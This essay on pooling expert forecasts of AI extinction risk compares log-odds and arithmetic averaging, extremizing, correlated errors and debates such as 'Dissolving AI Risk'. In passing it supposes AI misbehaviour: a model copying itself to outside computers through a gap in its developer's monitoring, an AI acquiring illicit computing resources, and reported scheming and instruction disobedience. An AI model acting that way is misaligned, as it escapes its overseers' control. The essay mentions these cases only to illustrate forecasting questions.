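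The essay contrasts two framings of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied with a parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid. According to the essay, frameworks built on these pictures can fit the history of AI so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to 1, so people keep whatever preference they started with. New events may not help, since people can interpret them in opposite ways depending on their framework. If a new model finds a great many unknown security flaws, people using one framework would take this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control, while people using the other would take it as a warning that will bring regulation in time.

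According to the essay, the definition of the event is a further difficulty. A "permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that humanity never recovers, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that. Two people who try to make the definition precise may therefore estimate the probabilities of different events.

If this is right, perfect reasoners could share all their evidence and still disagree widely. An average of their log-odds would fall between the frameworks' values, at a point that depends on how many followers of each the survey happened to reach, so it would not estimate anything.

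A commenter answered with a story about aliens who see a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet. Nothing like it has ever hit them, but they can use physics to predict what will happen. The commenter thought AI was similar, because arguments about doom rely on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree on the mechanism of a collision, while people who argue about AI dispute the mechanism itself. The author added that more data helps only if one hypothesis makes it more probable than the other does.

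The commenter's argument is stronger. The essay's result holds for theories that predict everything observed so far equally well, and the author's defence assumes that the rival theories do. Real forecasters also disagree about things that people can observe, such as how fast AI will improve. The essay's own remedy depends on such disagreements, because it asks rivals to agree in advance on some visible step towards catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources, and on what it would mean if it happened. A weaker version of the essay's argument still holds, since today's evidence may be compatible with a range of values for θ, and part of the spread in estimates would then consist of differences in outlook that averaging cannot cancel.

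### Errors that lean one way

Even if θ exists, averaging removes errors only if the estimates centre on θ. Adding more forecasters doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts debated the same question for months, and their medians still differed by a factor of eight. If the evidence they shared supports one number, at least one group's estimates were probably centred on the wrong one. Selection could cause such a bias, since people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

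Averaging log-odds also assumes that errors are symmetric on that scale. This is at least possible for small probabilities, whereas errors can't be symmetric in percentage points, because nobody can be five points too low if the evidence supports 1%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers allows a rough check. The median answer to its general question was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In log-odds, 70% is 3.8 units above the median, and the point equally far below it is 0.12%. The lower end of the range, 0%, is further away than that, so the answers are skewed towards the low end in log-odds and towards the high end in probabilities. Many of the zeros are presumably rounded, so it is hard to say how skewed the underlying beliefs are.

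Outliers are a problem for averaging even when errors are symmetric. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution, the θ that makes the reports most probable is their median. The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds then no longer matters, because the median is the same on both scales.

### Updating before or after pooling

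Supporters of log-odds pooling also point to external Bayesianity, the property that a group can update on new evidence and pool its probabilities in either order with the same result. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%. They then see an event that both consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 3.9% and 80%.

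| Order | Log-odds pool | Arithmetic pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 28.7% | 57.8% |
| Update first, then pool | 28.7% | 41.9% |

If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four, it also multiplies their geometric mean by four, so averaging log-odds gives the same result whether people update before or after their estimates are pooled. The group therefore updates like one person who follows Bayes' rule, a property called external Bayesianity. Neyman and Roughgarden note that other pooling methods share this property but call this one arguably the most natural. Sevilla cited the property in his case for averaging log-odds but considered it weaker support than the accuracy tests.

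Mennen called the property "actively undesirable" in a pool that treats all experts alike, because it means ignoring what new evidence shows about their reliability. In the example, suppose the event has an 80% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. The forecaster at 50% then gave the event a 50% chance, and the forecaster at 1% gave it only 20.6%. When it happens, the more worried forecaster has predicted better, so their weight should rise from 50% to 71%. With these new weights, the arithmetic pool of the updated forecasts is 57.8%, the same as if the analyst had pooled first and then updated. The log-odds pool gives the same result in either order only if its weights stay fixed, which ignores what the event showed about the forecasters.

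Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but replied that pooling provides no such evidence. Mennen's objection is strong when forecasters hold rival models, since an event can then be evidence for one model over another. It is much weaker if they differ only by noise, because one event is little evidence of who forecasts well, and the average of a large group is already close to θ. A long record of resolved forecasts could justify unequal weights, but nobody has such a record for human extinction.

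### Scoring rules and their matching averages

Another argument for log-odds comes from the way tournaments grade forecasts. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a score, and it is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, as tournaments often present it, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

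Eric Neyman showed that each of these scores has a matching way to average forecasts. In his example, one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Someone who knows nothing about pooling could pick one of the two forecasts at random, and the first row below gives the average score for that.

| Report | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
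| One expert at random | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Arithmetic pool, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Log-odds pool, 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 30% improves on the random pick by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other report guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, the largest guaranteed improvement is about 0.11, and it comes from reporting 25%, the log-odds pool. Under the Brier score, however, 25% does worse than the random pick if the event happens.

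Neyman and Roughgarden prove the general result. Suppose a client pays you for a single forecast under a proper scoring rule, and you pay several experts a share each under the same rule. Each scoring rule has a matching way to pool the experts' forecasts, which maximises your worst-case profit and makes your profit the same whatever the outcome. The matching pool averages probabilities for the Brier score and log-odds for the logarithmic score.

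Despite the theorem, someone who cares about the logarithmic score can still use the arithmetic pool. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the power means between them all do at least as well on that score as the individual forecasters do on average. Means outside this range can do worse.

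Neyman expected log-odds pooling to do better under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, and didn't recommend choosing the pooling method to match the score. He thought the choice of method and the choice of score should rest on the same judgement about small probabilities. Pooling the log-odds of 1% and 50% gives about 10%, while pooling those of 0.01% and 50% gives about 1%. The logarithmic score also treats 1% and 0.01% as very different. The Brier score and arithmetic pooling are adequate for someone who considers both probabilities practically zero.

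Ord looked at the decisions people make with the pooled number. In one of his examples, you choose between something worth 10 for certain and a gamble that pays 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1%, so it is worth about 5. Ord would take the gamble. Sevilla came to think that the use of a number should not affect the pooling. He argued that the ideal pool is the probability you should give the event after hearing all the reports, which is the same whatever you do with it. That seems right, and it means that the pool has to come from an account of how the reports arose, such as the noise model or the rival hypotheses of the previous section.

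### What the accuracy tests found

The best-known evidence for log-odds pooling comes from geopolitical forecasting. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) draws on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 events. Its method averages the log-odds and then pushes the result further from 50%, a step called extremizing. This method beat several widely used alternatives. According to Sevilla's summary of the results, plain log-odds averaging also beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

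Forum user Simon M then ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. He scored each pool twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Pool | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts count more |
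|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The log-odds pool had the best score of the three in every column, but the weights mattered more than the pooling method. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice the gap between the arithmetic and log-odds pools.

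In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver found the two averages about equally good. His 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two averages rarely differ much.

More recent tests on AI forecasters have not repeated the success of log-odds. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) paired language models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about real-world events, and checked how often a pair matched or beat the strongest model in its comparison group. Of 1,121 pairs, 70 did so with a simple average of probabilities and 52 with a simple average of log-odds. If pairs within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score also count, log-odds leads 375 to 345. With weights learned from separate training data, the weighted average of probabilities succeeded for 315 pairs and the weighted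 average of log-odds for only 84.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared averaging log-odds with averaging probabilities on an AI system's repeated forecasts of the same question. Averaging log-odds was not consistently better. Repeated runs are about as close as anyone can get to forecasts that share one reading of the evidence and differ only by noise, so this result counts against the simple error model. However, the runs may have been too similar to show a clear difference between the methods.

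The median also has some recent support. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that in forecasting-tournament data, with thirty forecasts per question, the median generally did better than the arithmetic mean, as one would expect if errors include many outliers.

### Did log-odds win because the crowds were too timid?

Mennen had another explanation for the results of the human tests. Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, so it will score better whenever a crowd is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to 50%. In that case, its better score would not be evidence about the shape of the errors.

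Averages of forecasts are probably underconfident. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, cites theoretical and empirical work showing this for the arithmetic mean, and a later result that extends it to every average that stays within the range of the individual forecasts. The log-odds pool is such an average, so it should be underconfident too, though usually less so than the arithmetic mean. Data from Satopää and colleagues fit this. *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of their method, reports that the best factor by which to multiply the pooled log-odds was between 1.161 and 3.921, and a factor above 1 means that the pool was underconfident.

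Mennen predicted that the advantage of log-odds would vanish if both averages were as extreme as they should be. Sevilla tested this on the Metaculus questions by making each average more extreme by a range of factors and keeping the best one. The two averages then had identical Brier scores, but log-odds still did better on the logarithmic score. Sevilla chose the factors with hindsight and called the result only suggestive, but it supports a good part of Mennen's explanation.

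Metaculus users also tended to overestimate the chance that interesting events would happen, which favored any pooling method that gave lower probabilities. In Simon M's recency-weighted test, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities scored even better than the log-odds pool, although it has little theoretical justification. When Sevilla reversed all the questions, so that "yes" became "no", the geometric mean did much worse. The community's forecasts also changed over time, from 22% underconfident before 2020 to 4% underconfident afterwards, by Metaculus's own measure.

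For AI risk, correcting either fault would lower the pooled number, since most estimates are below 50%. But nobody knows whether people who forecast extinction are too timid or too alarmed, because there is no long list of outcomes to check their forecasts against. Simon M's script for the Metaculus test used only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so the test included nothing like the estimates of 0.01% and below that make the two pools differ for AI. Even if it had, the Brier score would barely have penalized errors in them. If the right answer is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores only 0.00008 worse on average than one who says 1%.

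Tests over long periods are rare. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be fully resolved until 2022. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers concentrated on changes in national borders and in countries' nuclear status, which are slow-moving and have low base rates and known antecedents. Forecasters can start from the frequency of past border changes, but they have no such frequency for superintelligence because humanity has never built one. The tests are therefore a fair reason to prefer log-odds or the median when human crowds forecast ordinary geopolitical questions, but a weak reason to do so for AI extinction.

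### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is the clearest example of this choice for AI. Its headline figure is 1.6%, while its arithmetic mean is 9.7%. Bates surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires every step in a series to happen. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that they had finite log-odds.

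A single low answer anywhere in the chain makes the overall risk low. Most of Bates's distribution of possible risks was therefore near the low end, as was the geometric mean of odds, but a long tail of high risks raised the arithmetic mean.

The critics who preferred the arithmetic mean agreed with Bates that the distribution represents a set of worlds we might be living in. One asked readers to imagine equal chances of living in a world with no risk, a world with a 50% risk and a world where doom is certain. The overall risk in this example is 50%, but the geometric mean is useless for calculating it.

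One commenter who defended averaging log-odds treated the spread of estimates as a set of opinions. The commenter argued that the arithmetic mean gives too much influence to anyone with a high estimate, since one dissenter among ten can keep the average above a tenth of their own estimate, however low the other nine are. The commenter cited the accuracy tests and saw no reason to treat AI risk differently from other complex events. They thought the essay's real mistake was treating the answers for different steps as independent, when it should have calculated each person's total first and then pooled the totals.

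Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is inconsistent with Bates's interpretation that we probably live in a safe world. That interpretation treats the respondents' answers as describing different possible worlds, which calls for the arithmetic mean. If the answers are instead noisy readings of one number, 1.6% might be a reasonable estimate of it, but then the spread shows only how much people err and can't support the interpretation. It would also be strange for the pooled estimate to be so far below what respondents typically said. Bates's summaries of their beliefs, including their direct estimates of the overall risk, came out at very roughly 10% to 50%.

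The survey also contains some evidence about where the spread came from. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers on most steps but differed on whether humanity could correct a misbehaving AI after it had gained some power. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about one in two, and experts put it at three in four. This step accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' overall results. That pattern looks more like a disagreement about how the world works than random error. Some respondents also told Bates that they could not answer accurately with one number because their own distribution had two peaks.

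## Estimates as separate evidence: why independence supports neither average

Averaging cancels errors only if they are largely independent, but independence alone doesn't justify averaging. Forecasters can also be independent because each knows something the others don't. Their estimates then contain different evidence, and averaging wastes part of it even if nobody has made a mistake.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a toss land heads, which is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each says 2/3. If they watched the same toss, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice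 and the pooled probability should be 4/5. The reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

### Adding up the evidence

By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts a person's log-odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose everybody starts from the same prior, the probability before any of them has seen private evidence, and let λ (lambda) be its log-odds. Person *i* then sees evidence that shifts their log-odds by sᵢ, and reports

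ℓᵢ = λ + sᵢ

Somebody who knew everything that all *n* people know would start from λ once and add every shift:

pooled log-odds = λ + s₁ + … + sₙ

Since each shift is the reported log-odds minus the prior's, this equals

pooled log-odds = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) − (n − 1)λ

This rule, the multiplicative pool, multiplies all the reported odds together and then divides by the prior odds *n* − 1 times, because each report already includes the prior and multiplying *n* reports counts it *n* times instead of once. The derivation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, meaning that if you already knew whether the catastrophe would happen, learning one person's evidence would not help you guess another's.

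If two people both estimate 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, both averages give 25%, but the result of the multiplicative pool depends on their priors.

| Shared prior | What each person's evidence did to the odds | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Divided them by 3 | 10% |
| 25% | Nothing | 25% |
| 10% | Multiplied them by 3 | 50% |

If the prior is 50%, both people have found reassuring evidence, and together they have twice as much of it. If the prior is 10%, both have found alarming evidence. The pooled probability is therefore below both reports in the first case and above both in the second, whereas an average always stays within their range.

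Low priors make the effect larger. If two people start from one in a million and each arrives at 1%, the multiplicative pool is 99%. Moving from one in a million to 1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and a second, independent piece of evidence that strong raises the 1% to 99%. This result sounds absurd for AI because hardly anybody believes that two worried forecasters have independent evidence that strong.

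### Which rule fits which information

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, choose the pooling rule according to the information people have. They favour geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no event is the log-odds pool, when everyone has the same information, even if they interpret it differently. They favour multiplicative pooling when each person's information is private apart from a shared background.

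They argue that if a climate panel has discussed all its evidence and every member says 90%, the panel should say 90%. But if each member started much lower and reached 90% through private evidence, the panel as a whole knows more than any one member, and its probability should be higher than 90%.

External Bayesianity, the property that a group can update and pool in either order with the same result, makes sense for information that everybody receives. For private information, Dietrich and List instead require that the result be the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools meet this requirement.

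For example, let two people share a prior of 10% and both report 25%. One of them then finds further evidence that multiplies the odds by four, and moves to 57%. The multiplicative pool of 57% and 25% is 80%. If they had pooled first, they would have reached 50%, and the same evidence would then have raised that to 80%. The log-odds pool gives 40% if one person updates before pooling but 57% if the group updates afterwards, because averaging two people's log-odds halves the effect of evidence that only one of them has used.

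Dietrich and List defend the arithmetic pool as a fair procedure but deny that it can be justified as a way of getting at the truth. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only pool that both preserves unanimous opinions and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second property fits a democratic idea of group opinion and prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing a result by adding other events.

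This doesn't undermine the case for averaging rival hypotheses, because a mixture's weights change with the evidence, unlike the fixed weights of the pool they reject.

Fully shared and fully private information are also only the two extremes. If some members share information that others lack, or if their private evidence is correlated, neither the geometric nor the multiplicative pool is correct without adjustment. Even in the purely private case, the analyst has to know what prior people started from, which surveys on AI risk do not collect.

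### Two cases in which averages can combine separate evidence

An average can sometimes recover everything that people know separately. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove this for geometric pooling under strict conditions in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. Everyone has the same prior, learns a true fact that rules out some possible states of the world, and knows which facts each of the others might have learned. Each person also reports a probability for every possible state, whereas a survey would ask about just one event. The geometric pool then equals the shared prior updated on everyone's evidence, while the arithmetic pool does so only if they all learned the same thing.

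In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example with two tosses of a coin. You see the first toss land heads, and a colleague sees the second land tails.

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Your probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Your colleague's probabilities | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Arithmetic pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
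| Geometric pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric pool gives the right answer because it assigns zero probability to any state that anybody gives zero probability, and here that leaves only one state possible.

The result depends on getting the whole row of probabilities from each person. If an analyst asks only for the chance that the two tosses differ, you and your colleague would each say 1/3. Both averages would then be 1/3, although your combined evidence makes it certain that the tosses differ. A survey that asks only for the probability of extinction from AI doesn't collect the whole row either, so the theorem doesn't justify averaging the log-odds of its answers.

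Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that the theorem gives much support to geometric pooling, even where it applies. Pooling by harmonic means gives the same results in these cases, and so does a crude rule based only on which states the other person has ruled out. If the two people have different priors, geometric pooling also mixes their priors, though you may want only the other person's evidence. Their most practical objection is that a person who lists their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses has told you what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them and update on the answer.

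In another example, two people start with the same prior over a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, and each then reports how probable they find each possible bias. The geometric pool of their reports is what one person with that prior would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together the two people saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but gives the evidence only half the weight it should have.

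Arithmetic averaging does well if the two people instead report the chance that the next toss will land heads. Suppose one has seen 10 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 heads in a different 100, so they report about 10% and 30%. The average, 20%, is close to what all 200 tosses support. The multiplicative pool, with a prior of 50%, gives about 5%, which is far too low. It fails because the two samples are not independent given the outcome of the next toss. Both depend on the coin's bias, so you would expect them to resemble each other even if you knew how that toss would land.

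Some evidence about AI comes from sampling repeated trials. For example, separate teams can test how often a given system disobeys instructions, and averaging the rates they find is sensible. Forecasters have no series of past trials to sample when they estimate whether humanity will keep control of much more capable systems.

### Evidence that is worth more in combination

Adding up the shifts can also give too low a probability. In the debate over averaging, Toby Ord described a game in which a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately tells you the chance that C will win. If both say 50%, neither has the king, so C has it and is certain to win.

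Any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. The multiplicative pool gets closer. The prior chance that C wins is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and each report of 50% doubles the odds, so the pool gives 2 to 1, or 67%. This is still wrong because the two cards are not independent given the outcome. If C doesn't have the king, A or B must have it, so they could not both have said 50%.

Sevilla thought the example unusual and later credited Eric Neyman with the condition that excludes it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) discuss this condition as "weak substitutes" in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* It requires that a piece of information improve the forecast less the more you already know. In Ord's game, the expected squared error of your forecast is 0.222 before you see any card. Seeing A's card reduces it to 0.167, and then seeing B's reduces it to zero. The second card reduces the error three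 times as much as the first, so the game violates the condition.

Neyman and Roughgarden give a more extreme example. Two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert alone can only forecast 50%. Someone who saw both bits would know the answer, but no method of pooling the two forecasts can recover it.

The weak substitutes condition excludes too few cases. Neyman and Roughgarden use a cryptographic scheme that splits a secret among several people to build a case in which the condition holds but no pooling method does better than trusting one expert at random. They therefore add a stronger condition, projective substitutes, which requires that when one expert's information becomes public, any group of experts gets better at predicting what any other group believes.

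Evidence about AI could easily violate both conditions. For example, one person might know that a model can copy itself to outside computers if nobody is watching, while another knows that its developer's monitoring has a gap. Each fact alone may be only mildly worrying, but together they would alarm anybody. The two people would recognize the danger if they talked to each other, but pooling their probabilities would not reveal it.

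### Extremizing as a correction for partly separate evidence

Most groups lie somewhere between sharing all their evidence and sharing none. Extremizing, which the previous section described as a cure for underconfident crowds, can be understood as a correction for this. If L is the average of the reported log-odds, the general form is

pooled log-odds = λ + d × (L − λ)

The factor *d* multiplies the distance between the prior and the average. Setting *d* = 1 gives the log-odds pool, which is right when everybody has the same evidence, and setting *d* = *n* gives the multiplicative pool, which is right when all the evidence is separate. If the evidence is partly separate, *d* should be somewhere in between. Satopää and colleagues likewise conclude that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

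The usual push away from 50% implicitly assumes a prior of 50%, and this assumption matters a lot for AI risk. The table applies the formula to the five forecasters' estimates from the first section, which range from 0.01% to 95%.

| Shared prior | All evidence shared (d = 1) | Partly separate (d = 2) | All evidence separate (d = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 0.16% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
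| 1% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 91% |

Extremizing lowers the estimate if the average is below the prior and raises it if above. A forecaster who thinks extinction extremely unlikely before hearing any arguments about AI should therefore be alarmed when well-informed people with separate evidence arrive at 4%, while one who starts from 50% should be very reassured by the same reports. Surveys don't settle which forecaster is right, because respondents never state a prior and probably don't share one.

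Neyman and Roughgarden show that knowing the prior is valuable. They measure how much someone with all the experts' information would improve on the prior, and compare pooling methods by the share of that improvement each guarantees. With five experts who meet the stronger condition, picking one at random guarantees 20%, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging and then extremizing away from the prior guarantees 41%. The extremizing factor they recommend rises towards about 1.73 as the number of experts grows. Their results are for estimates of numerical quantities under squared error, so applying them to log-odds is an extrapolation.

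Sevilla made that extrapolation and tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Extremizing away from 50% improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted log-odds pool from 0.116 to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36% improved it to 0.106. The second result benefits from hindsight, because 36% was the share of these same questions that had resolved "yes". It still suggests that the starting point can matter as much as the decision to extremize, but for human extinction there is no such share to use as a starting point.

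### How much separate evidence do AI forecasters have?

Most people who estimate AI risk argue from the same public material: books, essays, experimental results and the progress of AI models. Employees of AI companies may know of unpublished results, and specialists know their own fields better than others. But much of what they learn soon becomes public, and group discussion, such as the months of debate in the XPT, spreads more of it.

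Satopää and colleagues would object that people with access to the same information don't all use the same parts of it. Two forecasters may listen to the same campaign speech, but one attends to what the candidate says and the other to how the audience reacts, so their forecasts contain partly different evidence. Satopää and colleagues find this more plausible than the noise model. Similarly, an economist and a computer scientist could read the same report on AI and rely on different parts of it.

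This objection probably justifies some extremizing, but separate evidence can't explain most of the disagreement about AI. If a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 50% differed only because each knew things the other didn't, sharing that information should move them both substantially. With a shared prior of 5%, for instance, both should end up near 1.9%. But the XPT's debates changed few minds. The participants seem to have disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant. Adding up their shifts from the prior would therefore count the same evidence several times, under a different interpretation each time.

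### How many independent estimates is a survey worth?

If many forecasters rely on the same material, they will also share some mistakes. Suppose *n* people's errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of *m* completely independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

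m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between estimates, ρ, is 0.5, a hundred estimates provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. The effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the answers from the 1,321 AI researchers who responded to the general question in 2023 count as fewer than ten independent estimates.

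An analyst can also use the effective number of independent estimates to decide how far to extremize. In a simple model, each person's evidence is a reading of the truth with a normally distributed error, and the errors are equally large, with correlation ρ between any two. The correct extremizing factor *d* then equals the effective number of independent estimates. For a hundred people with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is about two, whereas the multiplicative pool would use 100.

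Correlated errors also make the pooled estimate much less certain than it looks. The range of 0.4% to 27% around the five forecasters' log-odds pool assumed independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the range becomes 0.02% to 90%. It widens partly because a shared error moves every forecaster's answer in the same direction, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them.

Nobody has measured ρ for estimates of extinction risk from AI. Without known outcomes, an analyst can only judge it indirectly, by asking where people got their views.

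### Do the high estimates have a common origin?

The blogger titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that concern about AI largely spread through one close-knit community. The argument starts from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. In titotal's simulation, a researcher estimates the danger of 100 threats to humanity and is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. The researcher usually overestimates the danger of the threat that seems worst, by a median factor of about 60,000.

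The simulation produces a different top threat almost every time, whereas real researchers keep naming AI. titotal attributes this difference to history. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to regard AI as the greatest danger in the early 2000s, wrote about it for a book edited by Nick Bostrom, and founded the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. That movement mixed with effective altruism, which became the most influential group in discussions of extinction risk. On this account, an early overestimate spread as people who shared it sought each other out and recruited others, and those who doubted it may have left.

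The forum user Jack_S commented on the essay that several people had recognised the danger separately, often before anybody ranked or quantified threats. Jack_S found it hard to believe that social influence alone had convinced people as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of modern AI) and Chinese academics. Jack_S granted that community ties had helped the idea spread, but thought people had mostly accepted it on its merits. Newer evidence, such as AI systems' hacking abilities and signs of scheming, had in Jack_S's view strengthened it since.

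Jack_S is probably right that copying can't explain all of the concern. Hinton and Bengio had long careers in AI outside that community and could judge the arguments for themselves. But people who reach the same conclusion separately can still make the same mistake if their arguments share a flaw. Separate discovery makes ρ lower than copying would, but not close to zero. Low estimates can be correlated too, for instance if many sceptics rely on the same comparison with past technologies.

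titotal's history is more convincing for specific groups than for everyone who worries about AI. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, so their estimates may well share a source. Counting each of them as a separate witness would exaggerate the evidence for a high risk. A common source doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, though, since a sound argument can also spread through a community.

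The factor of 50,000 also depends on an assumption about how dangerous threats really are. The simulation draws threats from a distribution in which a real probability of one in a million is far more common than one in a hundred. titotal calls this the part of the model most likely to be wrong. Another commenter blamed the result on the choice of numbers, and when titotal allowed a wider range of real dangers and smaller errors, the median overestimate fell to a factor of somewhat over 100. A reader who doesn't accept such a low starting probability for AI can agree with the whole history of how the concern spread and still reject the conclusion that the risk is tiny.

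## The same choice in climate science, earthquake hazard and discount rates

Climate science, earthquake engineering and economics have also had to decide whether their experts differ because of error or because they hold different models. The answer mattered a great deal in these fields, and they had more data to check it than AI risk research has.

### When not to combine experts

In his 1996 essay *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, published in *Climatic Change*, the physicist David Keith answered that it seldom is. A year earlier, he and Granger Morgan had interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and found more disagreement than official summaries of the science conveyed.

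Keith argues that averaging experts' estimates does little harm if the experts share a model of the climate and differ only in how they estimate some quantity within it. But they often start from different ideas of how the climate works, and then the average describes a climate that none of them believes in.

Keith points out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. A theory doesn't become twice as likely to be true because its inventor trained twice as many students. Equal weights therefore need a justification. Unequal weights do too, since an analyst who needed to consult experts is badly placed to judge which of them is right.

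Last, he advised analysts to work through the policy question separately with each expert's judgment. If the same policy comes out best every time, they don't need to combine the judgments. If the best policy differs between experts, the decision maker should know that the choice depends on a scientific dispute, which an average would hide.

The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler argued for pooling in a 1999 review, *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*. They accepted that a decision maker sometimes needs only the individual judgments and a test of how much the differences matter, but said that an analyst often has to feed a single distribution into a larger model. They also compared consulting more experts to enlarging the sample in an experiment.

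Their practical point is hard to avoid, because a decision implies weights even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a precaution is justified if the risk is above 5%, and one expert says 0.1% while another says 50%. A government that takes the precaution is acting as if the second expert had at least a 10% chance of being right. Someone still has to make that judgment under Keith's advice, but it is the government instead of the analyst, which may well be appropriate.

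The comparison with a larger sample is weaker. A bigger sample helps if the experts scatter around the truth, which Keith doubted. Climate scientists have since tested this assumption on their own models.

### Two ways to read a set of climate models

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Research centres build their own models, and an international project collects the results into an ensemble, which contained 23 models in 2013. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, suggest that one can regard each model as the sum of its builders' many expert judgements. On that view, an ensemble is much like a survey of experts.

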